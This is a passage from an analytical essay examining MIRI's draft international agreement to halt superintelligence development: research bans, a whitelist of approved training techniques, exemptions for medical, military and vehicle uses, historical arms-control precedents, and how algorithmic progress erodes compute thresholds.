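| Training methods | Methods for general-purpose AI that significantly raise capability or dramatically cut computation | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency |
| Training outside monitored sites | Methods that would enable superintelligence there, or that developers optimise to evade the compute limits | All distributed training methods, and methods for consumer hardware |
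| Chip fabrication | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |
| Approaches other than machine learning | Only if they meet the general condition | All research |

The website's text would restrict a method that trained frontier models with 1 per cent less computation, but the paper's text probably would not. The website's fifth category reflects doubt that AI will keep its present form. A note there cites AlphaGo, a leading system of 2016 that doesn't fit neatly into today's stages of pre-training, post-training and inference.

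The article in the paper's text covers methods for training, but the commentary would also prohibit better algorithms for running a finished model (inference). A researcher who found a way to make existing models reason more efficiently, without changing their weights, could cite the article to argue that the work was legal.

The two chip categories aren't limited by words like "significantly". Phone processors and AI chips are made in the same factories, so a finer process developed for phones also makes better AI chips possible. Someone would have to decide whether next year's phone process is a material advance towards superintelligence. Monitoring this research should be easier than deciding what to forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's lead author, suggests working with the companies that sell chip-design software, such as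 Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and with the few factories able to make the most advanced designs.

The restriction on training outside monitored sites may come too late to remove the danger. Robi Rahman of MIRI used published experiments to simulate training spread over many small groups of chips. According to MIRI, he found that groups too small to trigger monitoring could together exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. Stopping further research would keep this expensive, but a rich government could already try it. It is also unclear whether Article VIII would allow Rahman's study. He wanted to know whether developers could evade compute limits and how to detect evasion, but his results would also be useful to a developer planning to evade the limits.

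The technical body's Research Controls division classifies all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue if the state monitors it and makes it available for review. The state must prevent prohibited research and punish people who do it. The classification therefore determines whether a scientist has to file reports or could go to prison, but the article gives no criteria for making it.

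Parties also may not assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that no state could escape responsibility when a project crosses borders, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third. A university course on existing methods should remain legal, since the ban applies to research. But a doctoral supervisor would have to foresee whether a student's project might lead to prohibited research.

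### The list of approved techniques

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. American and Chinese inspectors check the code against the whitelist before a run starts.

The whitelist also helps enforce the research ban. Scher expects that a group that secretly found a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would want to use it on a large one. Most large clusters would be monitored, so the group would have to show inspectors its code, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The check can't catch a group that also trains its final model on hidden chips, but if the rest of the agreement worked, the group would have few of those chips and would gain less from its discovery.

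Neither Article II nor Article IV defines a single "technique." Approving something as broad as "gradient descent" would permit almost everything, while approving only exact settings would make routine work illegal. The draft reduces this problem a little by letting the technical body approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer can make during the run. Two approved techniques could also combine to produce something new. Training data is a harder problem, because developers can improve a model greatly just by choosing better text. Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI models may write, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover.

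The draft also leaves open whether the whitelist is public. A public list would reveal the best methods that companies had kept secret. If the technical body left those methods off, their owners could not use them in monitored runs. A confidential annex could approve a secret method for its owner alone, although inspectors from the rival country would still see the code.

### What counts as a material advance

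Suppose ten university groups each publish a way to save 10 per cent of training computation. Together the methods save about 65 per cent, but no single paper reduces computation "dramatically". The invention of the transformer, which Scher and colleagues credit with a 7.2-fold saving, would clearly have met that standard. Their wording therefore covers large single advances better than a series of small ones, although they describe the accumulation of small ones as a danger in its own right. Research Controls could treat the whole line of work as restricted, but then the word "dramatically" would no longer limit which research is covered.

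Replacing the adverb with a number would help less than one might expect. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at small and large scales. A group that tests its method on eight chips can't be sure how much compute the method would save on eight thousand without running the kind of training that the agreement forbids.

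Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained network, creates a different difficulty because its findings can also make AI more efficient. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that a third of a network's units do nothing for the first half of training, and that a simple correction makes training much faster. She was trying to make AI safer, but whether Article VIII applies depends on what the research would do, regardless of its purpose. In a similar case in 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a network that continue repeated patterns. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tests based on that work to design H3, a network meant to process long texts faster.

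The draft requires each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. The researcher would have to report her discovery rather than publish it. Research Controls would then have a strong reason to classify interpretability as controlled rather than prohibited. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until scientists can make superintelligence safe, and a ban on studying how networks work would delay the research needed to reach that point.

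A medical model that uses a new general method can be both permitted and restricted, because the draft allows research on specific applications only if it doesn't advance general capabilities. In 2015 Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues in Freiburg published U-Net, a network design for outlining cells and other structures in microscope images. Several years later, developers used versions of it in general image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Nobody in 2015 could have reliably judged how much U-Net would contribute to general capabilities. A rule might let a hospital use its model but forbid it to publish the method, so other hospitals couldn't check or copy the work.

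In all three examples, legality depends on a forecast of how other people will use a result. Parties could instead ban research on named subjects, such as optimisers for general-purpose models. That would rule out more harmless work, but a researcher could tell before starting whether her project was covered.

### Watching people instead of chips

Chip monitoring would miss much of this research. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP of total computation. The draft allows clusters twice that size to remain unmonitored, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the reporting threshold for training runs. At the speed MIRI assumes, eight H100s would perform that much computation in a day and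 a half.

Testing which ideas work at scale takes more chips, which makes researchers easier to detect. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s, so inspectors would have to pay attention to the researchers too. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how many people might matter.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
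| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the contributors named in six companies' reports on their models, which gave 2,708, and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The lists are from 2024 and 2025 and don't include what each person can do. The estimate of hundreds is partly based on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

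A government could interview 5,000 people and keep track of where they work, but it couldn't do this for tens of millions. The small number is reassuring only while advancing AI takes rare skills. A list of those 5,000 would miss a talented student who had never worked at a large company, and such a student might find a new approach that needs little computing power.

Scher describes 28 mechanisms that could help enforce the restrictions, and regards whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most effective against secret projects. States could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared AI companies, he prefers automated checks that show an inspector only suspicious code. Companies might also have to register research plans in advance,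 which would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for a deliberate violator to claim ignorance.

Scher informally estimates that making the research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate covers only effort, and the remaining researchers could achieve more than a group of that size normally would if AI did much of the work. Scher doesn't try to settle which research to restrict and assumes that someone else has drawn the boundary. Code reviewers, human or automated, would need that boundary to be defined before they could apply it.

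### Earlier attempts to control knowledge

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their materials from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act defines the information by subject, so a physicist who sketches even a poor bomb design knows that the rule applies.

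In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing his article. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter with similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech. Secrecy had failed to protect the idea, but no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, because building one also takes fissile material and a great deal of engineering. The physical barrier to dangerous AI research is much lower, and companies and universities had published most of its basic methods before anyone proposed restricting them.

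Until 1996 the United States controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Scher and colleagues cite this as a case in which the government held back a technology's development and use by private companies. The controls forced Netscape, an early browser maker, to give most foreign customers a version with weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by it in eight days. But the controls did not stop the knowledge from spreading. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back into computers. In 1996 the government moved most encryption products to ordinary export rules, and it relaxed those considerably in 2000.

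Foreigners could also develop encryption on their own. An AI agreement binding both the United States and China would try to prevent that kind of independent development in AI, but a state still couldn't assume that others won't make the same discovery. British intelligence found a method of public-key encryption in 1973 and kept it secret, but American academics published essentially the same method four years later.

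Governments have also tried paying experts to work on other things. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in Moscow in the early 1990s with American, European and Japanese money, gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 study, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured willingness rather than actual moves, but it is decent evidence that the grants helped. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the center, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

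Scher and colleagues use the centre as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs and offering them incentives. Paying AI researchers would cost far more than paying Soviet physicists whose salaries had collapsed. If each of the 5,000 people in MIRI's estimate received $1 million a year, the annual cost would be $5 billion. Governments that believe superintelligence could kill everyone may still consider that cheap, though the payments would reward people for having worked on superintelligence.

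South Africa gave up a complete nuclear arsenal. By 1989 it had six simple uranium bombs and was working on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and workers dismantled the bombs and destroyed the design documents before he revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors examined the remaining records and facilities and found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb, though it had kept the highly enriched uranium. In 2004 South African police raided a factory that had made equipment for Libya's secret uranium enrichment plant. The people behind the work included engineers who had worked for South Africa's own enrichment programme or supplied it. Inspectors could verify that the bombs were gone, but destroying documents had not removed the engineers' knowledge.

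### Whether know-how can be lost

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a limited sense. According to the paper, designers need tacit knowledge as well as equations and drawings, and that tacit knowledge will disappear if design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one. People could still build nuclear weapons later, but they would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

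The early history of nuclear weapons supports the view that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as a design. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and still took four years to test its own. But much of that time went into producing plutonium, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a new nuclear state needs, from processing plants to a test site.

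An American experiment in the 1960s suggests a limit to the argument. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They never had to build the bomb, which would have required much of the tacit skill. Using a published computer program takes less of that skill, because a computer can run the code directly. A student who downloads a training program can have a small model the same day without understanding how the code was written.

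Large training runs take more skill. Meta's largest Llama 3 run stopped several times a day, and automated tools handled nearly all the interruptions. Building such tools probably takes experience with large runs. MIRI's draft would forbid runs anywhere near that size, so after twenty years few working engineers would have done one. But it would allow smaller runs, on which thousands of people could keep practising most of the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi's condition that design work stops would therefore be met only at the frontier, and a new project could start from whatever remained in use below it.

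Existing models are a more serious problem for the argument because they can supply some of the expertise. An engineer's skill fades after she stops work, but a model file from 2026 will be able to write training code just as well in 2046. Tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that current models are better at engineering than at judging research. Engineering skill may therefore survive in files while the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing is lost as the people who have it stop work or die. If models gain that judgement too, most AI research will need only computing power, according to Scher. Uninvention would then depend on controlling chips and capable models, and the loss of human skill would matter much less.

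*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to it. This broader approach is a better model for AI than waiting for experts to forget. If states closed the largest training projects, moved their staff to other work and stopped treating the research as prestigious, a future project would have to reverse all three changes at once. Each change would add some delay, even if none were permanent.

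Inspectors, however, need to keep their knowledge of how models are trained. They have to understand the old training methods well to recognise a new one, but two decades into the agreement most of them would never have trained a frontier model. Nuclear laboratories already face a version of this problem. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists trying to train successors to maintain bombs that they can't test. The technical body could let its staff practise on small models, but this would preserve some of the expertise that the agreement is supposed to let fade.

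### Free inquiry and vagueness

A ban on publishing and teaching certain ideas conflicts with a freedom that science depends on. It would also stop work that might cure diseases or make AI safer, and governments could use its investigators against critics. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the restrictions are necessary if the risk is as great as they believe, because limiting computation alone won't prevent superintelligence. They hope to keep the restrictions relatively narrow, with "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that the rules may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

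They respond to the worry about authoritarian government by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could give a handful of people control over superintelligence. They suggest shared international control, narrow powers and transparency to reduce the danger of abuse. The comparison persuades only someone who thinks superintelligence is likely fairly soon. If it is fifty years away, the agreement would create new police powers long before it prevented anything. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse several of his mechanisms for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

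The complaint about vagueness holds even if one accepts all of MIRI's fears. People should be able to know whether an act is a crime before they commit it, especially when the punishment is severe, and Scher and colleagues mention imprisonment as a precedent. In a footnote, they also suggest that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The intent required for that crime would be easier to define than a "material advance" is in Article VIII.

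MIRI addresses vagueness by letting researchers ask Research Controls whether a project is allowed. This would work well for a company planning a large project, but scientists often don't know what they will find. In 1975, biologists at a conference at Asilomar in California drew up voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Their task was easier because they could name specific experiments to avoid, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. Research Controls could publish similar lists for AI and treat everything else as legal until it announced a change. Some dangerous discoveries would be legal at first, but researchers would not go to prison for failing to predict them.

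The draft would also need a way for researchers to challenge a ruling. They may ask Research Controls to clarify or change a boundary, but only states can use the agreement's dispute process. A scientist whose project the division prohibited would have to persuade her government to take up the case, or hope that a court in her own country would hear it.

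## Exemptions and who receives them

Under MIRI's draft, a hospital may research better ways of reading X-rays without asking permission, provided the work doesn't advance general AI. But it still needs an exemption from the training ban to train an X-ray model with more than 10^24 FLOP, because the rules on research and training apply separately.

People use "exemption" for four situations. Something can be too small to count, fall outside a definition, be covered but permitted, or be covered but inspected more lightly. Strictly, only the last two are exemptions, because they free something from a duty that would otherwise apply.

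| Situation | Example in MIRI's draft | What still applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a threshold | A university laboratory with a few AI chips | No forbidden training, no linking up with other clusters | Nobody, unless the threshold changes |
| Outside the definition | Non-AI chips that one party sells to another | Nothing under the trade rules | Whoever writes the annex defining AI chips |
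| Covered but permitted | A medical training run above 10^24 FLOP | Supervision by the technical body | The Director-General, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Covered but inspected more lightly | A military data centre | Declaration, and checks for forbidden training | The technical body, subject to the same veto |

The differences matter most when someone breaks the rules. Inspectors can withdraw a permission because they know who holds it, but they have no list of the people who own a few chips. If the parties later decided to cover router chips too, inspectors would have no earlier count of them.

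MIRI describes its limit of 16 H100s as roughly the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory may not rotate its chips among sites to evade monitoring. The draft leaves a small gap for a laboratory with exactly 16 H100s, because its definition covers clusters above 16 but it explicitly allows only those below 16 to stay unmonitored.

A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s working together without any loss of speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, while a single cluster would need two years. The draft forbids linking them, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

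### Permission for large training runs

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The body can allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Safety evaluations can require training because testers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if someone removed its restraints.

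The article sets no upper limit on an authorised run and gives no test for "safe". MIRI's *Summary* gives "narrow safety or medical purposes" as examples, but the article omits the word "narrow". The Director-General could therefore approve a general-purpose model that a company intended to sell to hospitals. Authorisation also removes the draft's presumption about the developer's aim, so accusers would have to prove that an authorised developer was trying to build superintelligence.

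The presumption of approval may not help the applicant much. It binds the technical body, but the American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run, and nothing in Article IV requires them to follow the presumption. The article is also unclear about fine-tuning. If a hospital wanted to fine-tune an old model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the run would fall in the range where the body can presume approval, but it would exceed the separate limit for post-training. The article expressly mentions exceptions only to the higher limit.

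### Military and intelligence sites

Scher and colleagues expect some armed forces and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, even where their computers have nothing to do with AI. The draft still requires these agencies to declare their covered clusters. But at sensitive sites, the technical body may rely more on automated checks, give foreign inspectors less physical access and set stricter security rules for visits.

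The EU's AI Act goes further by excluding AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. These exclusions make some sense in a law mainly about products, but in an agreement to limit AI development they would exempt military data centres and research laboratories, two of the most likely places for a forbidden training run.

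Lighter inspection is easier to justify for a weather centre, which has little reason to train large models, than for an intelligence agency with 10,000 H100s. The agency's data may be secret, but its chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so occasional visits would be almost useless. Monitoring instruments would have to run continuously, because even a site with 1,000 H100s could finish two training runs of that size between monthly inspections.

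Inspectors might be able to monitor a data centre from outside. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could not enter former missile factories, but they watched the gates, where they could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic in a similar way, but they think this would give only clues. Unlike a missile, which has to leave through the gate, a trained model can be sent out over a cable or used inside the data centre.

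Lighter routine inspection would be easier to accept if a rival with suspicions could demand a closer look. The draft allows challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council approves each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own military sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, which prevents a government from vetoing an inspection of itself. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and the inspected country has no vote. Inspectors must then negotiate how much they may see at a sensitive site. No party is known to have requested such an inspection, so even this rule may be hard to use.

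### Private property

MIRI's draft lets owners keep their chips, whether inspectors monitor the chips in place or the owners have to move them and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider remote use overly onerous, since it resembles cloud computing. But cloud customers choose that arrangement and can usually change supplier, whereas a laboratory that bought its own servers may have done so to keep patient data on site or to experiment with the hardware.

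Owners would also lose some control over the chips they still owned. The technical body could slow the connections between chips or require devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it couldn't verify their use. The draft doesn't settle who pays for moving the chips or for the extra security. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them and offer incentives such as cheap electricity.

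In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention the power to take property as one way to centralise chips. The compensation requirement would clearly apply if the government bought out an unwilling owner. At the 2025 price they give, about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million.

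Other measures are less certain to require payment. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them set aside, so the rule covers movable goods as well as land. But in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court allowed a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, although the owners lost the most profitable use of their property. A ban on large training runs is closer to *Andrus*, because the chips can still run existing models. Forced relocation falls somewhere between the two cases.

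Giving inspectors access to data centres could raise a separate takings claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was a taking, but it did not extend that reasoning to reasonable inspections required under a government licence. Congress could therefore reduce the risk by requiring a licence to run a large AI data centre.

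The hardest case may be a data centre that must shut down because nobody can verify what it is being used for. If it had 100,000 H100s, the chips alone would have cost about $3.1 billion, at roughly $31,000 each. The owner would keep the chips but could not use them, and might have done nothing wrong.

### Exemptions in the 1922 naval treaty

The most contested exemption in the Washington Naval Treaty was for the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan each keep one battleship of the newest type, but Japan wanted to keep both *Mutsu* and her sister ship, *Nagato*. Hughes also wanted all three countries to scrap their unfinished ships, so it mattered whether *Mutsu* was complete, and naval-history websites disagree about this. Navy General Board lists her as still under construction when the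 conference opened, while Naval Gazing says she had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to Naval Gazing, donations from schoolchildren had largely paid for her, so the Japanese delegation feared that scrapping her would hurt public morale.

The talks deadlocked on 30 November 1921. Hughes then told the Japanese and British delegates, Kato Tomosaburo and Arthur Balfour, that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the other two countries would "have to build". Balfour asked for two ships of a huge new design, but Hughes insisted on a limit of 35,000 tons each. *The Naval Ratio*, a newspaper article of 14 December on Papers Past, reported that after a long meeting the previous day, the United States had agreed to let Japan keep *Mutsu*.

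Under the final terms in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the United States could finish two more battleships and then scrap two older ones, while Britain could build two and then scrap four. These four exemptions resulted from one for Japan. The exchanges raised the American total from 500,650 to 525,850 tons and lowered the British total from 580,450 to 558,950.

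Aircraft carriers converted from ships due for scrapping could displace up to 33,000 tons each, within a country's total carrier allowance. The US Navy built its two, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, at about 36,000 tons. It justified the excess with a clause permitting 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack, although that clause applied to rebuilding existing ships. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

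The treaty mostly required physical changes to ships kept for harmless purposes. A country could keep one battleship at a time as a target for gunnery practice, but first had to disarm it in largely the same way as a ship being scrapped. The United States, Britain and Japan could each keep two named old ships for non-combatant use after making similar changes to them.

The more thorough such changes were, the longer they lasted. Under a 1930 naval treaty, Japan kept the battleship *Hiei* for training after removing one of its four main turrets, its side armour and most of its boilers. The naval limits expired at the end of 1936, and by early 1940 Japan had rebuilt the ship as a battleship. *Mikasa*, an older ship on the 1922 scrapping list, became a museum with its hull set in concrete, and it is still there.

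### Exemptions in later treaties

Later agreements exempted goods for research, training and military uses that they did not forbid. Some set a fixed limit, while others relied on a description.

| Agreement | What it exempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nerve agents and similar chemicals for research, medicine or protection | One tonne per country |
| IAEA inspection agreements | Small amounts of nuclear material | One kilogram of plutonium per country, or an equivalent amount of enriched uranium |
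| IAEA inspection agreements | Nuclear material for submarine reactors | No fixed amount |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines | Mines for training in detection and clearance | "The minimum number absolutely necessary" |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks and other arms in museums or used only for research and development | No general fixed number |

The chemical limit applies to a country's total, so a government can't increase it by opening more laboratories. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it. The convention also permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement, and its parties have seriously disputed what that covers. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia maintained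 that the convention allowed its use. In 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.

The IAEA's one-kilogram exemption is an eighth of the agency's significant quantity for plutonium, the amount it considers enough for a bomb. The naval exemption could be far larger. A submarine reactor can contain hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a country may withdraw that material from normal inspections after making an arrangement with the agency. No country had used this exemption when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. China objected that the plan would spread weapons-grade material, and Australia replied that it would receive sealed reactors and would not enrich uranium. The dispute is about the risk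 of diversion, and nobody has shown that Australia has diverted any material.

Countries have interpreted the landmine exemption very differently. In the mid-2000s, Turkey and Brazil each reported keeping roughly 15,000 mines or more, while many others kept a few hundred or none. Campaigners have repeatedly criticised governments that kept thousands for years without using any in training. Deminers need some live mines to practise on, but a phrase such as "absolutely necessary" doesn't give inspectors a number to check stockpiles against.

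The main dispute over the European arms treaty was about who held the equipment. Around the time of signature in 1990, the Soviet Union tried to exempt the equipment of three army divisions by reassigning them to coastal defence, arguing that the treaty's limits did not cover land equipment under naval control. NATO members held up ratification until the Soviet government agreed in June 1991 to make equivalent reductions elsewhere. An AI agreement that excluded military chips would encourage similar transfers of civilian chips to military control.

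### When an exemption holds

Before accepting a rival's exemption, a government should ask what the rival could do by misusing everything exempt at once. If the total is too small to matter, as with one kilogram of plutonium, the exemption needs little further protection. If the total is large, the exemption is tolerable only when:

time to complete a violation > time to detect it + time to respond

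Inspectors can detect a violation faster if the owner has declared the exempt item and its permitted use is easy to tell from forbidden use. Physical obstacles slow reconversion. A sound exemption therefore limits the quantity, requires a declaration, allows a workable check and makes the item physically hard to convert back. The exemption for *Hiei* did all four to some degree, and rebuilding her took years, but once the treaties had expired the other powers no longer had a right to object.

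An operator can convert AI chips from answering questions (inference) to training within minutes. After that, the other parties' only protection is the time the training run takes. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s, the other parties would have little more than a day to detect it and respond. Slower cables between the chips would help, much as removing a turret did, because the operator would have to rewire the building before it could train efficiently. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference.

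### A driving model above the limit

Suppose a vehicle company asks to train a driving model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of video, sensor readings and text. The run would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Self-driving vehicles are on the draft's list of possible exemptions, so the Director-General could approve the run unless the United States or China vetoed it. The on-site inspectors would presumably still have to agree, and the company could use only whitelisted techniques.

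The text used to train a driving model is the main problem. Such a model benefits from understanding road signs and passengers' instructions, and in 2024 the self-driving car company Waymo built an experimental one, called EMMA, on Google's general-purpose Gemini. But a model trained on trillions of words may also learn to write programs and plan research, even if the company training it honestly intends only to sell cars.

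The weights would also be hard to control if the company installed them in every car. Someone who extracted the file could fine-tune the model on 30 billion tokens of general text and code with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the reporting threshold for training runs. This would take less than a week on 16 H100s. The exemption would then have given an unreported developer a model that the developer could not lawfully have trained.

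The technical body could make the request safer by attaching conditions:

- The company shows that a run below 10^24 FLOP would not produce an adequate driving model.
- The permission covers one run with a stated maximum, so leftover computation can't go into another model.
- The training data contain driving material and only a small vocabulary for signs and instructions. Inspectors can check this because they see all the data.
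- Inspectors test intermediate versions for programming and other general skills, and stop the run if it exceeds an agreed level.
- The full model stays in a monitored data centre, and the cars receive a much smaller one that does little except drive.

Approval would be reasonable under these conditions. If the company said the model needed the full set of text to drive well, the approving body should refuse, because it would be approving a general-purpose model that can also drive a car. The tests alone would not justify approval, since a model may fail them and still acquire the missing skills through fine-tuning.

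The company might instead ask to adapt an existing general model. That would count as post-training under MIRI's draft, which limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, so the same run would be thirty times the limit. The body would also know from the start that the model had general abilities.

### How generous to be

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement that exposes their intelligence agencies or stops work on medicines and safer cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militarily and economically powerful countries will join only if the agreement serves their interests. An exemption can increase safety if it brings in a country that would otherwise train AI models without limits. Refusing every exception can stall negotiations, as it did in 1921, when the conference deadlocked over a single Japanese ship.

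One country's exemptions can prompt others to seek their own. If China obtained permission for ten large training runs, the United States would probably ask for ten too, even if it had fewer good uses for them. Each approved model would give more people experience with large-scale training and create another model file to guard. MIRI's draft doesn't cap the total number of exempt runs, so the parties could gradually negotiate away the ban without breaking its rules.

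The burden would also fall unequally. A Kenyan hospital would need American and Chinese consent for a large medical run, but Kenya would have no vote on the Executive Council. The council may invite countries of its choice to its discussions. Its two initial members could each veto a decision by the technical body to tighten inspections at their own military sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that different inspection rules could weaken the agreement if countries saw them as unfair.

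The veto lets each rival block exemptions it considers dangerous, but either could also use it for commercial advantage. China could block an American car company's run and approve a similar one by a Chinese competitor. The United States would then have reason to block the Chinese company's run. The draft requires no explanation for a veto and gives the company no appeal. The Director-General is not a fully independent judge, because the two governments jointly appoint the Director-General and can jointly dismiss them.

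A limit on each country's total exempt computation would address part of this problem, as the one-tonne limit does for nerve agents. Each country could then choose between a driving model and a medical one without enlarging the exemption. Published criteria and written reasons for refusals would make favouritism easier to spot. The parties should be much more willing to let military sites keep data secret than to let them have more chips, because instruments can protect secret data but can't reduce the ability of 10,000 chips to train a model.

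## Changing definitions after signature

Even an agreement with no exemptions would restrict less each year as training methods improved. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. If it is C₀ at signature, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

The time it takes to fall a hundredfold is therefore:

t = log 100 ÷ log r

Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for r. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement is signed, the threshold for MIRI's outright ban, would take 10^22 FLOP about 4.2 years later. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep unmonitored, could then train it in a week instead of two years, and soon afterwards the developer would not have to report the run.

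The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. If it shrank threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to one H100 after two and a half years, and to one RTX 4090 gaming card a year after that.

### How fast the requirement falls

MIRI's threefold figure comes from research on language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about five to 14 months, so a hundredfold fall could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years. Image recognition improved at a similar rate, with *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) citing a halving time of nine months and a wider interval of four to 25 months.

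A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about twice as fast. They put 179 models on one capability scale by combining the models' results on 38 benchmarks. They then measured how much capability rises with compute inside three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share the same methods and data, and attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of family, since Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. They distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

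| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
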